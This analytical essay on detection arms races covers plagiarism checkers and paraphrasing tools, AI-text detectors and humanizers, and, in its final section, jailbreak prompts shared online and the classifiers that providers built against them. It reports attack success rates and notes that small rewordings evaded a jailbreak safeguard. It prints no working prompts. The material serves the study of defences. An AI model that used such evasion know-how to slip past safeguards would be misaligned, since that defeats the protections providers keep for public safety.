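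In *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools* (2017), Rogerson and McCarthy tested the first two tools that Google listed. They ran a paragraph and three references from one of their own articles through each tool and submitted the results to Turnitin from dummy student accounts.

| Text | Original words kept in the paragraph | Score for the paragraph | Score for the references |
|---|---|---|---|
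| Original | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Tool 1 | 77 | 0% | 72% |
| Tool 2 | 46 | 0% | 47% |

The first tool kept half of the original words, but Turnitin found no match. Most of the kept words were conjunctions, presumably too scattered to form long sequences. Turnitin matched more of the references because the tools left web addresses and long strings of numbers almost unchanged. The test covered only one paragraph and two tools, so we cannot infer from the zeros how a whole essay would have scored.

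Times Higher Education's *Online paraphrasing tools ‘facilitating plagiarism’* (2017) quotes Rogerson's view that getting through one assessment with a paraphrasing tool encourages students to use it again. This is plausible, since a student who hears nothing from the teacher can take that as a sign that the tool worked. But it is a teacher's impression, and she had no figures on how many students used the tools or used them again.

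Turnitin's vice president of marketing, Chris Harrick, told Inside Higher Ed in April 2017 that the company knew about the tools and was working on a solution. He did not consider them a big concern yet, because their output was so poor that teachers could easily recognise it. Four years and three months later, on 27 July 2021, Turnitin announced that it would catch more cases of synonym swapping without increasing false positives, but it did not say how many more.

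The problem began before the first of these dates and continued after the second. Rogerson and McCarthy cite a 2009 paper that already called the practice "essay spinning", and an earlier finding that Turnitin could detect some replaced synonyms. If we count from 2009, the improvement took about twelve years, and it was probably one of several.

At that pace, the time a tool takes to spread hardly matters. Even if a student heard about it a year after its release, the tool could still work for the rest of a three-year degree. Vendors may be slow partly because, unlike Hotmail, they have no volunteers labelling samples every day. When a teacher misses a paraphrased essay, nobody complains. Vendors also have reason to be cautious, because a false positive can lead to an accusation against an innocent student.

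A student's essay can remain on file long after submission. When Turnitin improved its matching of translated text in September 2019, teachers could generate new reports for old assignments. A spammer needs to get a message past the filter only once, but a teacher could in principle catch a plagiarist years later, after an update. The teacher would need some reason to check old essays again.

Students can also disguise an English source by translating it into the language of the course, so that none of the words match. To catch this, Turnitin's optional translated matching turns the submission back into English before searching for it. In 2019 the company switched this feature to neural machine translation. According to Rogerson and McCarthy, paraphrasing tools use much the same methods as machine translation, so progress in translation can help both students who disguise text and companies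 that try to detect it.

### The wording that tools leave behind

A paraphrasing tool may remove every match and still leave traces that a person can recognise. Before the student's question, Rogerson and McCarthy had received an essay on employee performance reviews that contained the phrases "constructive employee execution" and "worker execution audits". They interviewed the essay's author, who gave no plausible explanation. After they learned about paraphrasing tools, they entered "employee performance reviews" into one and got back "representative execution surveys".

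Some teachers had noticed the odd wording without knowing the cause. Others had attributed similar prose to clumsy paraphrasing or to translation from the student's first language, which can be innocent. A strange phrase is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of cheating until someone finds the source.

When many people use the same tool, the same mistakes appear in all their texts. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to substitutions such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" in published research papers, and called them tortured phrases. Their Problematic Paper Screener searches the scientific literature for known tortured phrases so that people can examine the papers it finds.

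The approach resembles Judo's because it uses the traces a shared tool has left in many texts to recognise the tool's next text. Its coverage depends on the tool. In Rogerson and McCarthy's test, one tool changed "plagiarism" to "copyright infringement" and the other to "counterfeit", so a phrase collected from one tool's output may not catch the other's. "Copyright infringement" is also a normal expression, so a screener could not sensibly list it.

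Authors who know which phrases the screener looks for can remove them before submitting a paper, but they can't quietly change papers that journals have already published. A public list therefore does less harm here than it would in a spam filter, at least for finding old papers. It would be hard to tell from counts alone whether authors had begun to avoid the listed phrases, because newer rewriting tools make fewer of these mistakes and the phrases would become rarer even without the list. People already have difficulty recognising text that large language models have rewritten.

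### Who can check an essay in advance

Turnitin's parent company once sold students a service called WriteCheck, which let them test drafts against Turnitin's database. In *The Effectiveness of Plagiarism Detection Software*, Schneier described a 2011 test of the service. The tester submitted a text containing many phrases from *New York Times* articles, and WriteCheck flagged a significant amount as unoriginal. The tester reworded the text for a few hours, and WriteCheck then approved it.

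Unlike Scan4You, WriteCheck belonged to the defender, who could in principle have compared successive drafts to learn how students disguised copied text. There is no public evidence that the company did this. It stopped accepting new subscriptions in November 2019 and withdrew the service in 2020.

Advance checks also help honest students, who can find a missing citation before it gets them into trouble. When Cranfield University moved to restrict its use of Turnitin, Wright (2008) argued that allowing several submissions should be part of preventing plagiarism. Turnitin later offered a compromise, Draft Coach, which lets students run up to three similarity checks per document while drafting. Teachers can also stop students from seeing similarity reports.

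Some people gained access to Turnitin without permission. In October 2018 the company reported that users had posted join keys, the codes for joining an account, on public websites. It stopped accepting keys from instructors that month and from teaching assistants in September 2019. Student keys continued to work, and Turnitin asked universities to remove them from public view. The company did not say how many outsiders had used the keys, or whether they were testing essays.

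A test could also backfire. Until October 2019, Turnitin automatically stored papers that instructors checked through a shortcut called Quick Submit, so a student who later handed in the same file could score 100% against his own test copy. Turnitin then let instructors choose where to store these papers, which solved a problem for honest users but may have made secret testing safer.

These accounts describe evasion spreading through channels such as classmates, forums, social media and advertising, but they don't measure how fast or how far it spreads. If Turnitin has kept the original files, it could investigate this by running new flags on old submissions to see when each trick first appeared at each university. A trick that moved from one campus to the next would suggest that students were learning from each other, while one that appeared everywhere at once would suggest a popular post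 or a new tool.

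## Detectors of AI-written text

A language model composes new sentences for each request, so an essay it writes usually matches nothing in a plagiarism checker's index. Turnitin and other vendors therefore sell detectors that judge from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Other companies sell "humanizers", which reword machine-written text so that detectors don't flag it.

### What the detectors measure

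Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model tends to choose likely next words, so another model finds its text easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A text's perplexity is 10 if every word has a probability of 1/10, and 50 if every word has a probability of 1/50. The detector treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

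Other detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine text. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, describe one from Pangram Labs, the detector vendor they work for. For each human document in their training data, they had a language model write another on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier could not learn to separate the two by topic.

*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that detectors may mistake academic writing in a second language for machine text because its recurring features make it predictable.

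When a text-matching checker finds a copied passage, the teacher can compare it with the source, but a detector's score comes with no source, so neither the teacher nor the student can check it. Drafts may not settle an accusation either. Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases* recounts an unverified Reddit post from September 2026 by a student whose supervisor had accused them of using AI. The student offered months of notes, drafts and version history, and the supervisor reportedly replied that version history could not rule out AI use at some stage.

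### Turnitin's updates

Turnitin launched its detector on 4 April 2023, for English only (Turnitin, 2023). It told British customers that it was bringing the product to market "at an accelerated speed" and so could not let them try it first. These are the main later changes for English, with dates from the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Fewer false positives at the start and end of documents |
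| 6 December 2023 | Detects AI text that a paraphrasing tool has reworded |
| 16 July 2024 | Hides scores from 1% to 19% |
| 27 August 2025 | Detects AI text that a humanizer has altered |
| 14 October 2025 | Catches more AI text |
| 12 February 2026 | Catches more AI text |

Paraphrasing tools existed long before Turnitin's AI-text detector, so students could use them against it from its first day. Counting from that day, Turnitin took eight months to update the detector for paraphrasing, compared with roughly twelve years to improve its text matching against the same kind of tool.

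The update time for humanizers is harder to estimate. According to Turnitin's press release, published by Scoop as *Turnitin Rolls Out Expanded Capabilities To Combat AI Bypassers*, these tools had emerged over the previous two years, which gives an update time of about two years. Even if Turnitin first learned of humanizers from Masrour and colleagues' survey of 19 such tools, which was out by January 2025, the update took seven months. The time may be shorter for some tools, because the 2023 paraphrasing update may already have caught their output. Turnitin may also have made changes without announcing them, and the notes do not include detection rates from before or after any update.

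Turnitin fixed some false positives much faster, within 50 days of launching its detector. False positives were customers' main concern, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). No one complains about an AI essay or a paraphrase that the detector misses.

None of the updates changed old reports, so a teacher who wants a new score for an old essay has to submit it again. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might get different AI scores. A student who tests a humanized draft therefore cannot be sure that the final essay will pass, though this will rarely matter because updates are months apart.

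### The humanizer market

Students can find humanizers without visiting a forum. When Masrour and colleagues wrote their paper, two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's GPT Store, which lists customised versions of ChatGPT, were humanizers. Vendors advertise mainly to students, but also to marketers who want search engines to accept machine-written blog posts. If a student took one month to hear of a new tool and Turnitin took seven months to respond to it, the student could use the tool for six months before Turnitin responded.

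Some humanizers were ordinary language models instructed to write more like a person. Masrour and colleagues sorted the 19 tools by output quality into a top group of eight, a middle group of four and a bottom group of seven. The worst tools inserted invented citations, strings of question marks and meaningless phrases. The researchers also had a language model compare each original with its humanized version and choose the more fluent one. It chose the humanized text 26% of the time for the top group, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom, although they tested only 25 samples per tool.

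A student who evades detection with a humanizer thus usually ends up with worse prose, much as a spammer does by misspelling words. Pangram has an interest in making humanizers look common and bad, and there seems to be no independent count of how many students use them. IT Brief New Zealand quotes Turnitin's product chief, Annie Chechitelli, as accusing humanizer companies of profiting from students' misuse of AI, but Turnitin also profits when universities worry about humanizers.

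### Detection before and after humanizing

Masrour and colleagues tested five detectors on student essays, machine-written essays on the same subjects, and machine-written essays that had gone through the better humanizers. The last two rows of the table show their own detector before and after they retrained it on humanized text. All the detectors used their default thresholds.

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
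|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% |
| Pangram's, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's, after retraining | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Binoculars, an open-source detector that measures how predictable text is, missed about two-thirds of the humanized essays. RADAR's result on these essays looks good only because it flagged more than half of the human-written text as AI-generated.

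Retraining helped Pangram's detector catch more humanized text, but it also made false positives more than ten times as common. Out of 10,000 human-written essays, the old version would flag 27 and the new one 340. When the researchers adjusted both versions to flag 5% of human essays, the old one caught 95.7% of humanized text and the new one caught 98.3%. Much of the apparent gain at the default threshold may therefore come from the new version flagging more essays of every kind. The paper does not compare the two at a false positive rate that a university would accept.

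Reliable labels for new malware take time to obtain, but a vendor of AI detectors can run a humanizer itself, so it knows that the output is humanized AI text. Masrour and colleagues bought only a basic one-month subscription to each service. Humanized text made up 0.68% of their training data, and they repeated it to compensate for its small share. A lack of labels is therefore unlikely to explain why Turnitin took so long. A more likely reason is the risk of false positives. When the researchers also trained on the output of the worse humanizers, their detector caught 98.9% of humanized essays but flagged 6% of human-written ones.

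They also trained a humanizer to evade their detector, using examples that had already got past it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output. But this was only one round, and an attacker with enough access to test against the detector could run more.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a more independent test. The two economists, who declare no financial interest, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They had four language models write matching passages and ran these through one commercial humanizer. The table shows the range of results across types of text and, for AI text, across models.

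| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | Humanized AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.75% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |

Pangram did very well, but Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that best separated these same passages, which inflates every detector's results. None of the passages were student essays. Masrour and colleagues had also used this humanizer in training, so Pangram's commercial detector may have learned to recognise its output. We therefore can't infer from this result how Pangram would do against an unfamiliar humanizer.

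In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model rewrote ChatGPT's answers to make them sound more human. Light rewriting made the answers easier to detect, because the small model added patterns of its own. A second, heavier rewrite moved many answers' scores towards the detectors' threshold, where classification is uncertain, but not clearly into the human range.

Students may not need a separate humanizer if they can get a language model to imitate a particular person's writing. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three detectors on human writing, AI text from a simple request, and AI text in the style of a specific author. The Decoder reports that none of the detectors missed more than 0.7% of the AI text from simple requests, but they did much worse on the imitations. On 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

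Some developers instead have their models watermark text as they write it. The model slightly favors certain words, and a matching detector can later look for that statistical preference. Masrour and colleagues tested Google's SynthID watermark on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked texts. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the unmarked texts, the detector caught 87.6% of the marked ones. After a paraphrasing program reworded the marked texts, the detector caught 5.4% of them, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

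Very low false positive rates are hard to verify. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Pangram gives a rate of 0.0041% for its latest model, or about one document in 24,000. At a threshold of 0.5, an earlier version flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human passages. That result rules out rates above roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence, but it is consistent with both 0.0041% and 0.1%. A university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year would make about two false accusations at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one.

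### What happened to "delve"

People also detect AI text without software, by looking for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", the best known. Judging by the references in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers pointed out several such words in March and April 2024, and posts about "delve" spread from 30 March. *The Guardian* covered the subject on 16 April, so everyone who used ChatGPT could learn within about two weeks which words to avoid.

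In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted how often each word occurred per 10,000 abstracts each month, using the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Words that two widely read studies had listed as typical of ChatGPT, such as "intricate" and "realm", became less common from April 2024. But "significant", which Geng and Trotta had identified in a less-cited paper, kept becoming more common. They concluded that authors were still using ChatGPT but had started to remove the words that might give them away.

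Another group had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have had a later effect. This is a good argument about the start of the decline, but it applies less to the following months, when authors could have been avoiding the words while the new model also used them less. The comparison with "significant" is weaker, because that word is so common that nobody would suspect a paper for containing it, however well known the list became.

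Later evidence gives more weight to changes in the models. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models used "delve" and "intricate" far less than the older ones. In real abstracts, the word "together" first became rarer and then much more common, apparently because older and newer models use it at different rates. Authors would have had little reason to deliberately avoid "together" or return to it.

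*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) finds a similar pattern in another language. The Korean words that became less common are those that 2024 models use most, while the words still rising in 2026 are typical of that year's models. This held for a Korean company's model as well as OpenAI's. With only five models, the study describes its results as consistent with a change of models, but not proof of one.

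Comparing words from well-known and little-known lists can test the effect of publicity more directly. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts in MDPI journals that contain each word. MDPI is a large scientific publisher. The first two words in the table come from the widely cited studies, and the other three come from Geng and Trotta's less-cited paper.

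| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovative | 1.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| comprehensive | 3.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Both words from the well-known lists stopped becoming more common, as one would expect if authors were avoiding them. But "crucial" fell further than either, while "enhance", which came from the same little-known paper as "crucial", kept rising quickly. Publicity from these papers cannot explain that difference, although authors may have heard about "crucial" elsewhere.

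Removing ordinary trends makes the contrast clearer. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* does this by extending each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 and subtracting the result from the word's actual share. For the MDPI figures, this method gives "crucial" an excess of 6.0 percentage points in 2024 and 3.8 in 2025, while the excess for "enhance" grew from 5.5 points to 8.1.

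The strongest sign that authors kept avoiding some words comes from *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Of 17 words typical of AI, 11 had more than doubled in use by 2024 compared with 2021–2022, and by 2026 seven of those 11 had fallen below their 2021–2022 level. If models had merely stopped favouring these words, their use should have returned to about that level. Authors may be deleting words they would once have written themselves, though newer models may also remove them when editing drafts. The study attributes the 2024 peak to a single generation of models.

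Most likely, authors reacted first and new models then caused much of the remaining change. Developers may also have changed their models because people complained about "delve", in which case the publicity influenced both authors and models. Either way, a detector that relied on a fixed list of words would have become less accurate within a year or two. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) finds that "delve" declined after mid-2024 while "underscore" kept rising, and warns that a researcher who uses a fixed list may mistake a decline in its words for a decline in AI use. The Korean study suggests publishing tables of word frequencies instead of lists, so that others can derive new markers as models change.

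Features that nobody tries to hide seem to last longer. In the conference papers, wording became denser and vocabulary wider after language models arrived, and neither change reversed when the marker words declined. Such features can help researchers estimate AI use across thousands of papers, but they are little help in judging a single essay. In Geng and Trotta's test, even Binoculars scored abstracts revised by a language model much the same as the originals.

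### When honest students learn to evade

False positives from AI detectors, unlike those from spam filters, give honest people a reason to learn evasion. A student who has been wrongly accused even once, or fears it, can benefit from the same tricks as a student who cheats.

In *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, Jacobs reports several examples, mostly from the writing instructor Dadland Maye. One student who had always written her own work began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector might flag them. Another, after being falsely accused, subscribed to several AI services and studied detection techniques to avoid another accusation. In a separate case, a checker on a school laptop rated an essay 18% AI-written, and the score fell to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without".

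The penalties can be severe enough to justify such precautions. The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* describes Marley Stevens, a student in Georgia who used Grammarly, a writing assistant that her university recommended. A detector flagged her paper in October 2023. She received a zero, went through a six-month misconduct process and lost her scholarship. In a survey cited in the article, 43% of American teachers of grades six to twelve said they had used AI detectors in 2024/25.

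These individual stories cannot show how many honest students take up evasion, but a rough calculation suggests that the number could be large. Suppose a university has 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 use AI against the rules and try to hide it. The other 9,000 each submit ten honest essays a year. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1% per essay and its errors are independent, it flags about 860 of these honest students at least once. If a quarter of those start using evasion tools, the university has about 215 more evaders, an increase of more than a fifth. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it has about 22 more.

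False positives are probably not independent, since a detector that wrongly flags one student's writing will tend to flag that student again. That would mean fewer students are falsely accused, each with a stronger reason to evade. But one false accusation can also affect many people who have never been flagged, because students react to what they hear. Maye's students began experimenting with AI tools after learning that dashes and other features of style might trigger detectors.

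Detectors can even lead students to use more AI. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model a writer who decides how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result. The writer wants good quality, but also wants to spend less time writing and editing and to avoid being flagged. They prove that under certain conditions some writers will use the language model more when there is a detector.

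A strict detector can push an honest writer towards AI, because even the writer's own draft may need editing to pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student's own draft contains 4 phrases that a detector would flag, and a machine-written draft contains 10. Each phrase makes the essay worse by 1 point, but the machine's draft has better content, worth 5.5 points. Without a detector, the student does better to write the essay alone, since the machine's draft loses 6 more points in style and gains only 5.5 in content. With a strict detector, the student has to remove the phrases from either draft. If editing takes effort worth 5 points for the student's draft and 10.2 for the machine's, the difference is only 5.2, and the machine's draft becomes the better choice.

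Jagadeesan and colleagues show that such writers can exist, not that they are common. In other cases a detector does reduce AI use, but the work can get worse if the writer gives up help that would have improved it.

Students who put their own essays through a humanizer as a precaution also make the vendor's job harder, because the result carries the tool's traces even though a human wrote the original. Masrour and colleagues therefore included humanized human essays in their training data, labelled as human. When they left those examples out, detection of humanized AI text fell slightly, from 97.5% to 95.6%, with about the same rate of false positives. Turnitin says in its notes that the "AI-generated only" category in its reports now includes AI text that a humanizer may have modified, but the notes do not cover how the detector treats humanized human text.

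Vendors have responded mainly by telling teachers not to rely on the score alone. Turnitin warns in its release notes that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and since July 2024 its reports have shown an asterisk in place of any score below 20%. The asterisk spares some honest students, but it also means a cheating student only has to get the score below 20%. Pangram advises teachers to talk to the student, examine the flagged passages and look for other evidence. The University of Bristol reminds its staff that false positives occur.

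Such advice may prevent unjust penalties, but it does little to remove students' fear of being flagged, because even an investigation that clears them can take weeks or months. Maye instead changed his rules to let students use AI for research and outlining as long as they did the drafting themselves, which left them less to hide. Jabarian and Imas propose regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, because they expect both detectors and humanizers to keep changing.

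## Jailbreak prompts shared online and the safeguards of language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse, such as helping to make a weapon. People who use jailbreaks try to evade the safeguards around the model itself, whereas a student who humanizes an essay evades a classifier that examines text the model has already written.

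Many jailbreaks are prompts to which users can add their own question. Anyone can copy such a prompt without understanding it, as with a finished spam message, but the prompt works for many different requests. The defender is the company that runs the model.

### What a provider can change

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Changing this behaviour usually means training and testing a new version of the model, which can take months.

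Many providers also run separate classifiers that check the user's request, the model's answer or both. These classifiers are usually much smaller than the model they protect, so the provider can retrain and replace them more quickly, without changing the model.

The provider can also restrict or close accounts. This works immediately against the account holder, but everyone else who has the prompt can keep using it, and the banned user may open a new account.

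All attempts reach the provider's servers, so the provider can search its logs for jailbreaks. Successful ones are easy to miss, though, like spam that gets past a filter.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels that users had given them.

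Most of the people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, a Discord user, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. In the comments, people often discussed whether a prompt worked, so readers could learn from others' attempts.

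To find related prompts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then used a standard algorithm to find groups with many links among their members. This produced 131 groups of similar texts, which the researchers call communities, although the people who posted the prompts in a group may never have met.

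The method gives better evidence of copying than most of the data on spam or malware. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and two people are unlikely to independently write texts that long and that similar. But the method misses anyone who put a prompt's idea in their own words, so it probably understates how far techniques spread.

About 90% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt spreads and acquires variants when it works, and otherwise soon disappears.

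Their tests support this only in part. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, prompts from the large communities succeeded 68.5% of the time, and a sample of prompts from the small ones succeeded 64.4% of the time. But 27% of the tested prompts from the large communities succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from the small ones. A provider that watched only the popular prompts would still have missed many that worked just as well.

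### How long the prompts took to spread

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large group of related jailbreaks started on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and Discord about a month later.

Another community started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found that members had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These users evidently thought sharing a prompt too widely would make it stop working sooner.

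These are some of the few direct measurements of spread time in any of the contests, but they show how long a prompt took to move between platforms. A post on a forum with thousands of members can reach many of them within a day, so a typical member may have learned of a new prompt in much less than 23 days.

Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks each month, but from September the websites supplied more than three-quarters. Some users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together on a website, as a kind of service, and used the forums more to advertise it. Their customers don't have to copy the prompt, much as Cutwail's customers didn't have to write their own disguises. Public websites are easier for a provider to monitor than private Discord servers.

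### Whether later versions still gave way

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the large communities on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited its models from answering, repeating each combination five times. They ran the tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 and tried another 129 prompts from the small communities. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version | Without a jailbreak | Large communities, average | Large communities, best prompt | Small communities, average | Small communities, best prompt |
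|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

These success rates are for models that are long out of date. The first column is high because many questions were about subjects such as legal advice or political lobbying, which the models often discussed even without a jailbreak. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

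The June version was barely more resistant to the prompts than the March version. In November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. Some prompts that had stopped working even made it refuse simple arithmetic. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

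Small changes in wording could evade this safeguard, just as small changes to malware can evade an antivirus signature. They raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Three unaltered prompts from the small communities, two of them from Discord, also still worked more than 80% of the time.

The first prompt appeared in January 2023, the June version came out five months later, and the November version came out ten months later. Judging by these versions alone, OpenAI took between five and ten months to update the model against these prompts. At that pace, a lag of 23 days before a prompt reached the websites did little to protect the model. But OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in other ways between versions, and some prompts appeared much later than January.

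Five jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked that whole time.

Users may also have adapted to OpenAI's updates. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released more capable versions with better security. But three peaks in a year could have matched the releases by chance, and longer prompts did not work significantly better than shorter ones.

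### Learning from a single example

After someone finds a jailbreak, a provider can try to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples this takes. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per type, and the researchers retrained a classifier on these and on harmless prompts. The generated attacks need no labelling by hand, just like text that a detector vendor has put through a humanizer itself.

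On average across three models, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and variants that the defender had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Much of this reduction came from the generated examples. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used all the generated examples.

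Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks. The patterns stopped most attacks of the familiar kind but did much worse on variants.

After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the result look better than it is.

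The benchmark measures how many examples a defender needs, not how much time. It assumes that the defender can recognise a harmful answer once the model has given it, so it leaves out the time needed to notice the first jailbreak. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker was reacting to the new classifier. In Wu and colleagues' contest over disguised network traffic, where the evader did react, each round of retraining achieved less than the one before. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence works may design attacks to evade it.

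A fast response, like Barth and colleagues' guarantee for reactive defenders, depends on no single failure being catastrophic. It works better against dangers that require weeks of help from a jailbroken model than against those that require only one answer.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their public trial

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to make jailbreaks harder to find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turns the rules into training examples, including translated and disguised ones. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the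 answer partway. To cover a new danger, the developer adds rules and generates new examples.

The main goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all questions on a subject. Someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is less dangerous.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 people actively took part and worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful testers mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

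The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, Claude.ai, which is too much for any company to deploy it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and it needed 23.7% more computing. With the prototype's wider set of rules, the improved method refused about 1.7% of traffic.

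Generated attacks are not revised after they fail, so Anthropic also invited the public to try to get past its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions between 3 and 10 February 2025. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have helped. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

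The trial was easier for attackers than real use would be. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In normal operation, it could watch for and investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if necessary.

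One universal jailbreak is too few to estimate how often people would find them. But if finding one takes around 3,700 hours of searching, a thousand people could do that much searching in less than four hours each.

### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing exposed a weakness in the design. Separate classifiers checked the request and the answer, so an attack could succeed if each text looked harmless on its own. The researchers built an "exchange" classifier that reads the two together, but it needed 50% more compute.

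To save computing, they then added a first classifier that needs less of it and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger one. In the final version, this first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations. It uses almost no extra computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

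| Design | Test attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 100,000 attempts | Computing, relative to the first design | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

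The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run one of the company's models.

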